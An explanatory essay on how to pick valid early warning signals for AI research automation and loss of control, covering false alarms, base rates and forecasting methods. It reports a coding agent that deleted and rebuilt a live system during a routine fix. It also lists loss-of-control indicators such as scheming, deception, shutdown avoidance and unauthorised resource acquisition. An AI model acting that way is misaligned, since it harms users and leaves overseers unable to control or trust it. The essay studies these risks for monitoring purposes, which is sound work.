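# Choosing Valid Early Warning Signals for AI: False Alarms, Late Indicators and Measurement Gaps

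## What an early warning signal is and what makes one valid

An early warning signal is an observation that people use to raise their estimate of the chance of a stated future event, called the target event, while they still have time to act. Coal miners took canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. Bank supervisors watch how far credit has risen above its long-term trend. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found this gap to be the best of several indicators at longer range. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) applied the miners' term to AI milestones that make many further advances possible. For AI, two target events get most of the attention: AI systems taking over the research that produces new AI systems, and people losing control of an AI system, with serious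 consequences.

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output, such as Anthropic's Claude. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and using other software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score models. It reaches saturation when the best models complete nearly all of it, after which it no longer measures how capable they are. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a human. The leading laboratories are the few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An internal model is one that a laboratory's staff use before it is released publicly, or that is never released. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems.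 *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

Laboratories, governments and forecasters use early warning signals for different decisions. A laboratory may need to know when human review of AI-written work is falling behind. A government has to decide what companies must report and which emergencies to plan for, and a forecaster wants grounds for revising a probability. They also differ in how much they can observe. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains (a leading indicator moves before the target event, a lagging indicator during or after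 it). They think laboratories are best placed to track it, but note that nobody has continuous, real-time insight into what models can do. Laboratories also have interests of their own. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing laboratories and concludes that good evidence of danger can fail to persuade a rival who suspects exaggeration, unless the rival can come close to checking it.

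### Forecasts, thresholds and incident reports

A forecast is a probability, for example a 10% chance that the target event comes within two years. A signal is an observation that gives people a reason to change that probability. The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis* describes indicators as "not predictions but evidence-based signposts". A forecast can fail while a related indicator keeps rising. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged, after six months, that Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had not come true. Yet the share of new code that AI wrote at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. That share was more useful than the forecast, and it would have been a mistake to stop tracking it because the forecast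 missed.

A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk that a system should not pass, at least without added protection. An alert threshold is the value of an indicator at which someone is notified or a planned response begins, and it must be reached before the safety threshold. If an indicator rises five points a month and the response takes four months, the alert threshold must be at least 20 points below the safety threshold. Economists have long used alert thresholds. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart treat an indicator as a signal only once it exceeds a set value, and then read it as a warning of a crisis within the following 24 months.

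AI measures mostly lack a set value that would trigger a response. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI has taken over, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that, as of October 2026, neither had proposed values at which those figures would trigger limits. Sarma and colleagues do suggest a threshold. If AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, they argue, planners who assumed human-level AI was far off should reassess that assumption. They are wary of tying automatic responses to such thresholds because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them.

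An incident report records harm, or a failure, that has already occurred, but it can also be an early warning signal for a larger failure of the same kind. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. The paper rates databases of such incidents as highly feasible to monitor but only of medium value for detecting loss of control.

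Most safety rules were developed by waiting for harm and learning from it, which works when accidents are frequent and survivable. But loss of control may not be reversible, and Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed case to learn from. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that a technology's effects are hard to foresee before people deploy it and may be too late to shape afterwards. AI research automation might do no visible damage when it arrives, and its first effect could be to shorten the time available for dealing with everything else.

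### The four outcomes

Once the target event and the alert threshold are fixed, there are four ways for things to turn out.

| | The target event follows | The target event does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **The signal appears** | Correct warning | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The signal does not appear** | Missed event (false negative) | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of target events that the signal precedes, or correct warnings divided by the sum of correct warnings and missed events. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without a coming event in which the signal appears anyway, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct silences. People tend not to count correct silences, but calculating the false alarm rate requires them. The predictive value is the probability that the event is coming once the signal has appeared. It depends on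 both rates and on the base rate, which is the probability of the event in that period before taking the signal into account.

The table is meaningful only with a time limit. Suppose someone in 2024 had chosen 50% AI-written code at Google as the alert threshold, with the 24-month window that Kaminsky and colleagues use. The signal would have appeared by autumn 2025, but nobody could record it as a false alarm until autumn 2027. Without a window, nobody could ever do so, because the event might still happen later.

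Lowering an alert threshold reduces missed events but adds false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) compares these costs for a bank regulator. Acting on a false alarm incurs the cost of the regulation, while missing a crisis incurs the full cost of the crisis. A correct warning also has costs, because the regulator pays for the regulation and bears whatever part of the crisis it fails to prevent. The regulator should worry more about false alarms when crises are rarer and regulation is more expensive.

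For AI, Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low threshold because they think overspending a little on monitoring is better than missing a major development. That seems right for monitoring, which is cheap, but much less clearly right for halting a training programme or passing a law. Sarma and colleagues list the possible harms of premature regulation, including compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and research that nobody then pursues. These harms are easy to underweight because nobody can count them. It would probably be sensible to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for any action with serious downsides.

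### Five conditions of validity

A valid signal comes early enough, is rare when no event is coming, responds only to the event's causes, can be measured, and keeps its meaning once people act on it. Other fields have similar lists. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), training material for intelligence and police analysts, requires an indicator to be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. That list omits timing, the requirement that Drehmann and Juselius discuss at greatest length.

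The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is a simple indicator that illustrates these conditions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In this example, the target event is AI systems doing nearly all of the AI research at a leading laboratory, including choosing what to study.

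Lead time is the interval between the signal and the target event, and it has to be longer than people need to notice, decide and respond. Drehmann and Juselius want at least a year's notice of a banking crisis, because data arrive late, officials wait to see a trend, and banks get a year to comply with higher capital requirements. They also rule out warnings more than five years ahead, because restrictions in the middle of a boom draw criticism that can undermine them. Code share looks like a leading indicator because agents took over much of the programming while people at Anthropic went on choosing the goals. But the share covered most of its range in about 15 months and cannot go above 100%, so it has little room left to move, however near or far the event may be. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that warning signs in general assume a lag between one milestone and the next, and that in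 some cases progress after the first could be very rapid.

Code share does worst on the second condition. Pherson Associates define an indicator as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without the thing they indicate. They recommend testing an indicator by writing down several different futures, asking how likely it is in each, and discarding it if it fits them all. Anthropic describes three futures. In the first, AI improvement stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. We should expect a very high share of AI-written code in all three, and also at a games studio that has bought good coding tools but does no AI research.

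A confounder is a factor unrelated to the target event that also moves the indicator. Company policy is an obvious confounder for the share of code written by AI, because managers can raise the share by telling people to use the tools. The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the typical engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Some of the remainder is not handwritten (it includes auto-generated code and AI-written lines that the company's tracking missed), so the true human figure is lower, perhaps much lower. Still, the share alone doesn't show whether AI is doing the engineers' old work or adding a lot of new code on top of it, and Anthropic says that some of the new work would not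 otherwise have happened.

Three figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI were in circulation in the first half of 2026. The first, above 80%, covers lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that top engineers at the two companies put the share of their own code at 100%. All three figures can be accurate because they cover different code, but whether an alert set at 85% would have gone off depends on which one its designer had in mind. There is also a measurement gap, the difference between what an indicator records and the quantity it stands for. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, as Anthropic cautions, and they don't show who decided which experiment was worth running.

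The last condition is that the signal stays reliable once people know it is being used. Pherson Associates describe the same problem in intelligence analysis: "Targets learn your indicators and adapt." A measure tends to rise when managers want it to. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, internal documents at Meta set a goal for late 2025 of having agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. In interviews carried by Michigan Public (2025), some software engineers described pressure to make up work that supposedly used AI, to please their superiors. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one such incentive there. A regulator's limit would create the opposite incentive. If an AI-written share of code above 90% triggered an inspection, a laboratory could credit each line to the engineer who approved it and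 report a lower share the next quarter, without changing how anyone worked.

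## Stating the event and listing candidate signals

Judging a signal requires first specifying the event it should warn of, the decision it informs and the lead time that decision needs. A fall in job advertisements for junior programmers could be a decent signal for a labour ministry deciding when to expand retraining. It would be nearly useless to a security agency worried about what a laboratory's internal model can do, because the model might have existed for a year before employers changed their hiring.

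Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products, and later it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to the first stage and labour policy to the last. The gaps between stages vary widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a labour ministry can't wait for the last stage to start preparing, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

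### How the definition changes the answer

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Suppose both forecasts are right and a signal appears in 2040. If a signal counts as correct only when the event follows within ten years, this one is a correct warning of high-level machine intelligence but a false alarm for full automation, which is 76 years away.

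It isn't clear why the two answers differ so much. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also cite the gap as an example of how question framing changes people's answers. If framing explains much of it, some of those 69 years reflect how the questions were asked rather than what people expect from AI. The dates also look late now. The survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, and by early 2026 the median on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was about 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though on easier criteria.

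What counts as loss of control depends just as much on wording. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define it as a state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* is looser, requiring only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately and that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A US Senate bill of September 2025 is broader still, and includes any system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope.

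The incident in which a coding agent deleted a live system at Amazon Web Services probably meets the bill's definition. It does not meet the definition that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use, because the outage ended after 13 hours. Someone who adopted the bill's wording would therefore be looking for early warnings of an event that has probably already happened.

Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

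### Milestones on which others depend

Cremer and Whittlestone's method for finding "canaries", or early warning signs, starts once someone has chosen an event, and they concede that it doesn't help with that choice. The first step is to ask experts what AI still lacks, rather than which milestones lead to human-level AI. Machine learning researchers have no special training in listing those milestones, but they know the limits of the methods they use every day.

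Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, tried this in 2020 with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or AI-related computer science, and the others came from fields such as psychology, philosophy and animal cognition. They were asked, among other things, what deep learning, the technique behind today's models, would never be able to do. Cremer and Whittlestone drew 34 milestones from the answers, including common sense, grammar and causal reasoning. Their target event was AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the survey's.

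The second step is to draw a map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Ideally a mixed group of experts draws the map and argues about each arrow, but in this trial the two authors drew it alone. They call it one of many possible maps and cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible.

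The third step is to pick the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. The 2021 version of the method also accepts bottlenecks, milestones that block progress toward an important later one. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with voter manipulation. Campaign operatives might say that people stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and one of these, such as sentiment analysis, might turn out to be the canary.

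The 2020 map produced two canaries for human-level AI. One was symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into abstract parts and recombine them. The authors expected this to help unlock grammar and mathematical reasoning. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and update knowledge, which they expected to help with continual learning and with acting in irregular environments that give little feedback. The 2021 version added the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

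Models have since reached several of the later milestones. Grammar is no longer an obstacle for them, and Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that by September 2026 they had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level mathematics. But it is unclear whether the first canary gave any warning of these milestones, because neither paper set a test for when a model has symbol-like representations.

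The record on flexible memory is harder to reconcile with the map. Sarma and colleagues cite an October 2025 framework in which long-term memory was still a critical deficit of current systems. Yet by December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, and horizons have lengthened since. Long software tasks only partly resemble the irregular environments on the map, but agents made a lot of progress on these tasks while their memory remained weak. Cremer and Whittlestone could fairly reply that an arrow means "more likely", not "necessary", but then almost no outcome could count against the map.

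It is also unclear what counts as memory. An agent that saves notes to a file, rereads them and corrects them arguably has flexible memory as the experts described it, but it might still fail a psychologist's memory test.

The method seems better at producing a list of candidates than at ranking them. It would probably work better on a narrower event, as Cremer and Whittlestone expect. For the automation of AI research, for example, experts could map concrete tasks. One plausible bottleneck is deciding which experiments are worth running, and a group could write a test for that before drawing any arrows.

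### Indications and warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, start from behaviour instead of capability. They borrow a method called "indications and warning" that intelligence agencies use to track threats. In their usage, an indicator is a behaviour that could in theory signal loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

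- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the intended ones;
- manipulation, including the targeting of vulnerable users;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training;
- drift, in which a system gradually stops behaving as its developers intended.

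They combine these with warning levels, which run from 0 to 5.

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in ordinary use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
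| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrections fail; harm at scale |

They report that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and deployed systems. This seriously weakens the list as a warning device, because once every indicator has been ticked off, further ticks add no information. They also write, on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* page, that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true only if the seven behaviours, as observed so far, are weak evidence of that potential.

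The levels help somewhat, but not all of them are useful as warnings. Incidents in ordinary use have already ruled out levels 0 and 1. Level 5 nearly restates the definition of loss of control, so reaching it would be the event itself rather than a warning. That leaves the steps from 2 to 4, but the report's summary of the levels gives no numbers for "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread". The summary also lists four conditions for level 4 without specifying whether one is enough. If one is enough, the Amazon Web Services outage might qualify on measurable harm alone, but if all four must hold, the world could be far from level 4.

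To detect rising danger, observers would need to measure how often the behaviours occur, how serious they are and whether safeguards stop them. Frequency has to be measured relative to use. Suppose people record 40 cases of deception in a year with 10 million agent tasks, and 100 cases the next year with 50 million. The count has more than doubled, but the rate has halved, from four per million tasks to two. The recorded rate also depends on whether people recognise the behaviours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the report notes that people often dismiss such behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches".

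A better measure might be the share of attempts that got past existing safeguards, along with the time before anyone noticed. It would also be worrying if a behaviour that developers trained out of one model returned in the next. The institute expects loss of control to be incremental, with a model first withholding information, then misleading people, then acting against their intentions. One system that did all three to pursue the same goal would be stronger evidence of loss of control than many unconnected reports of deception. But the incremental path is an assumption, and a sudden failure could skip the middle stages.

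### Indicator tables and key risk indicators

Sarma and colleagues provide two tables that help in listing candidate signals. The first rates the robustness of signals of how soon AGI might arrive. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts are rated "high". The continuation of scaling laws (models improve regularly as developers add computing power and data) is rated "medium". Specific predicted dates and forecasts of economic impact are rated "low".

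According to a note under the table, these ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts. Computing power could grow steadily for years without indicating when the event will occur. The high rating for investment is also questionable, even as a measure of consistency and independence. Sarma and colleagues observe elsewhere that the firms spending the most often make the boldest claims about timing, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other. Firms may also spend because they fear falling behind a rival.

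The second table covers five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, AI research automation, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and capabilities relevant to national security. For each area, it lists the current status, something to monitor, and the dispute that progress would help to settle. For AI research automation, it suggests monitoring the share of research and engineering tasks that AI substantially automates and AI's contribution to new research directions. Increases in both would be evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development.

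This link between an indicator and a disagreement is the table's best feature. The status column, however, goes out of date quickly. It places models well below experts on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although an earlier chapter of the same report gives one Google model a score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The table also sets no values or dates, partly because Sarma and colleagues distrust automatic triggers.

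Quantitative risk modelling requires a tighter link between signal and event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parts that people can estimate. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The paper then pairs each part with a key risk indicator, a measurement of an AI system that gives indirect evidence about that part. In practice, it uses benchmarks as indicators. Expert testing and trials of people working with and without AI are more thorough, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Incident reports are still too scarce.

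A benchmark must meet three main criteria. The best models must score well below the maximum, the research community must accept the benchmark as meaningful, and its tasks must match the behaviour in the scenario. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues also exclude benchmarks that use another AI system for scoring, prefer a small number of realistic tasks to thousands of multiple-choice questions, and require tasks that can be ranked by difficulty.

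The ranking lets them pick a task and ask experts: if this is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop a given type of malware? Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability. An official could then decide how much risk is tolerable and set the alert threshold at the corresponding score.

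The first two criteria are in tension. Murray and colleagues judge community acceptance partly by citations, which take time to accumulate, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark may therefore gain acceptance shortly before it stops being useful. The curve also depends on expert judgement throughout, and the method's extensive testing so far has been on cyberattacks. Applying it to loss of control would be harder, partly because there is no baseline rate of such events without AI.

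### Ranking questions by how far the answer would move a forecast

All these methods tend to produce more candidates than anyone can monitor. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to rank them. The research team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

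Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. The team used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to change their forecast after learning whether the event happened. The team's score is a percentage of the maximum possible value, but a simpler version is easier to follow. Suppose a forecaster gives a target event a 10% chance and is considering three questions.

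| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| B | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |
| C | 95% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.4 points |

Question A has a 20% chance of moving the estimate up by 20 points and an 80% chance of moving it down by 5, so the expected size of the movement is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A "yes" to question B would move the estimate much further, but it is so unlikely that watching for it tells us much less on average. Question C is like asking what share of the code at a leading laboratory is written by AI. Almost everyone expects a high number, so they learn little from seeing one.

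The interviews produced much better questions than the team found on forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions compared scored higher than all ten popular platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from eight people making quick judgements about very unlikely events. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

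The score also doesn't account for lead time, which early warnings need. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The answer would be informative, but for most purposes it would come far too late to serve as a warning. People choosing signals should therefore discard candidates that would come too late before ranking the rest.

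They should also expect to disagree about the ranking. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who were worried about AI tended to learn most from questions about alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics tended to learn most from questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A committee with both kinds of member probably needs some signals that would shift each group's views.

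### A specification for one event

One of the interview questions is a good model of precise wording because people who otherwise disagree could still agree on the answer. The question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have caused one of several specified harms, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The specification below applies the same approach to AI research automation. It uses the four stages of research that Chan and colleagues distinguish, and its numbers are illustrative.

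| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target event | For three consecutive months at one leading laboratory, AI systems carry out all four stages of research in at least 90% of projects: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Staff do no more than approve or reject. |
| Test | Outside auditors draw 200 projects at random from those three months and check the records. The sample result is final. |
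| Date of the event | The first day of the three months |
| Window | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| Decision | Whether a government places permanent inspectors inside the laboratory |
| Lead time needed | Nine months: one to check the figures, two to decide, six to recruit and vet inspectors |
| Candidate signals | AI systems propose more than half of the experiments that staff approve; AI systems complete multiweek research projects unaided; AI systems substantially automate more than half of research tasks |
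| Rejected candidate | Share of code written by AI, which is already near its maximum |

The first candidate comes from looking for a bottleneck, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommend. The other two adapt conditions under which Sarma and colleagues would reconsider a long timeline. Forecasters could rank all three by expected movement before anyone pays to collect the data.

If a laboratory's true share were exactly 90%, a sample of 200 projects would usually give a figure between 86% and 94%, so the two sides could argue over a borderline result for months unless a rule makes the sample final. Dating the event from the first day of the period, rather than from the audit, keeps a late signal from looking early. Approval also needs a definition, because a researcher who rejects nine proposals in ten is still choosing what to study.

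Writing down the lead time shows when no signal could give enough warning. If monitoring starts on 1 January 2027 and the event happens before October, even a signal on the first day would give less than nine months' notice. Recruiting and vetting inspectors take six of those months, so a government that takes the early dates seriously should start both now and wait for a signal only before deciding to place the inspectors.

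## Estimating how often a signal will be a false alarm

A government that waits for a signal before placing inspectors in a laboratory needs to know how likely the event is once the signal appears. When the event is rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings, because years without the event vastly outnumber years with it. It is therefore easy to overestimate how likely the event is after a signal that precedes nine events out of ten.

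### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose the target event has a base rate of 2% a year, and a signal has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a major AI event. Out of 1,000 such years, 20 lead up to the event, and the signal appears in 18 of them. It also appears in 98 of the other 980 years. So 18 of the 116 signals are correct, a predictive value of about 15.5%.

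Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098). A shortcut is to multiply the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here the ratio is 9, so the signal raises the odds from 2:98 to 18:98.

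For the predictive value to reach 50%, false alarms can be no more common than correct warnings. That requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.018 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.8%. Improving detection helps far less. A signal that detected every event but still had a 10% false alarm rate would have a predictive value of only 17%.

A false alarm rate as low as 1.8% is very hard to confirm. If a signal stays silent through ten quiet years, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1.8% would take about 160 quiet years without a single false alarm. Monthly checks of the indicator add less evidence than their number suggests, because one month's value usually resembles the last.

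The base rate matters just as much, and people's estimates of it for AI differ by large factors. Someone who gives the event a 10% chance this year should raise that to 50% after seeing the same signal, while someone who starts at 30% should go to 79%. So two people can agree on how good a signal is and still disagree about whether to believe it. If the signal does not appear, someone who started at 2% should go down to about 0.2%.

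### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

An indicator's detection rate and false alarm rate both depend on the alert threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the indicator carries no information, the curve is a diagonal line, so a threshold that catches 60% of events also goes off in 60% of quiet periods. A good indicator's curve rises steeply at first because some thresholds catch most events with few false alarms.

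In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated these curves for ecological collapse. Ecologists had proposed that a population's numbers swing more widely as it nears collapse, so rising variance could serve as a warning. They had tested such indicators mainly on systems known to be heading for collapse, so they learned little about false alarms.

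Boettiger and Hastings used three data sets: a simulated population in a slowly worsening environment (40 observations), a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters were pushing towards a crash (16 observations), and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation (121 observations). They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse, and generated 500 artificial histories from each model. Since they knew which model had produced each history, they could count both false alarms and missed collapses.

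The paper then compared two indicators: an upward trend in variance, and a likelihood comparison, which measures how much better the collapse model fits a history than the stable model does.

| Data set | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
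| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did little better than chance. If the base rate of collapse were 2%, a variance alarm for the water fleas would raise the probability of collapse to only 2.2%, and an alarm from the likelihood comparison would raise it to 5%. A single pair of error rates isn't enough to rank two indicators. In the simulated population, variance does slightly better if the user needs to catch 90% of collapses, but the likelihood comparison does far better if the user can tolerate only a few false alarms.

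These are best-case results, because the artificial histories came from the same models that the indicators are based on. Real systems can also collapse without any gradual approach. And trends appear by chance. In one simulation of a stable system, another popular indicator rose strongly.

AI indicators usually resemble the water flea data more than the ice core data. A laboratory that publishes an indicator once a quarter needs ten years to produce 40 observations. Many indicators, such as the share of code written by AI, also rise whether or not the target event is near.

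### When an alarm that is probably false is worth obeying

Scientists conventionally treat false positives as the worse error. Boettiger and Hastings consider this dangerous for early warnings because it implies preferring a missed catastrophe to a false alarm. A simple rule that weighs the harm from each kind of error avoids building in a preference either way.

Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the event is coming, and that acting in time avoids a loss of L. If the probability of the event is p, acting avoids an expected loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C ÷ L. With a cost of 1 and an avoidable loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. A predictive value of 15.5% is well above that, so the signal is worth acting on even though about five in six of its alarms are false.

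Over the 1,000 years in the first example, a government that never acts loses 20 in each of 20 events, or 400 in total. One that acts every year pays 1,000. A government that acts only when the signal appears pays 116 for its responses and loses 40 in the two events that the signal misses, or 156 in total. The signal is valuable because its appearance raises the probability of an event from 2% to 15.5%, which is above the 5% line where acting becomes worthwhile. When the signal doesn't appear, the probability falls to 0.2%.

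The same arithmetic helps to choose a point on the curve. For the likelihood indicator in the simulated population, a strict threshold with 5% false alarms and 61% detection gives a total loss of about 217 over the 1,000 years. A loose threshold with 55% false alarms and 90% detection gives 597, which is worse than never acting. But if the avoidable loss per event is 200 instead of 20, the total is 957 at the loose threshold and 1,621 at the strict one. A rule such as "always catch 90% of events" doesn't account for the size of the avoidable loss.

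L is the loss that acting would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total damage. If acting would prevent only a quarter of a loss of 20, L is 5 and the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, so the same alarm no longer justifies acting.

Very large losses cause a different problem. They push the threshold towards zero, so any alarm seems to justify action. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to this reasoning in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces with a critic's replies. Etzioni compared planning for unlikely AI catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty makes it rational to believe in God however improbable God is. Such an argument can support contradictory actions equally well.

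The critic answers that human-level AI arriving soon is much more probable than the car accidents and house fires that people routinely prepare for. That seems to answer the charge that the probabilities are tiny, but it does not make the cost rule usable when L is a guess spanning several orders of magnitude. It is then probably better to ask which responses are cheap enough to be worthwhile across the whole range.

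### Warning signs that AI has already passed

People have been naming AI milestones as warning signs for decades, so we have an imperfect record to check. The table below counts a milestone as a false alarm if general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, did not follow within ten years.

| Milestone | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | False alarm |
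| Beating a top professional at Go | 2016 | False alarm |
| 90% accuracy on Winograd schemas | 2019 | Open until 2029 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2025 | Open until 2035 |
| Formulating its own learning problems | Unclear | Too vague to score |

Chess is a clear example of a false alarm. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that some people once thought a computer champion would require progress towards general AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, observers mostly learned that a computer could play chess with methods that were useless for almost anything else.

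Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a harder case. Yudkowsky thought its methods were much more general than Deep Blue's, and considered whether it might be a sign of general AI within ten years. Those ten years ended in March 2026, when the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was still about 2033.

Winograd schemas are sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous unless the reader knows something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" must be the trophy. Hector Levesque proposed them as a test in 2011, expecting the test to require common sense (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the original questions scored 57.1% in 2018, and that another scored 90.1% a year later. According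 to that paper, weaknesses in the test let systems pass without the intelligence it was supposed to measure.

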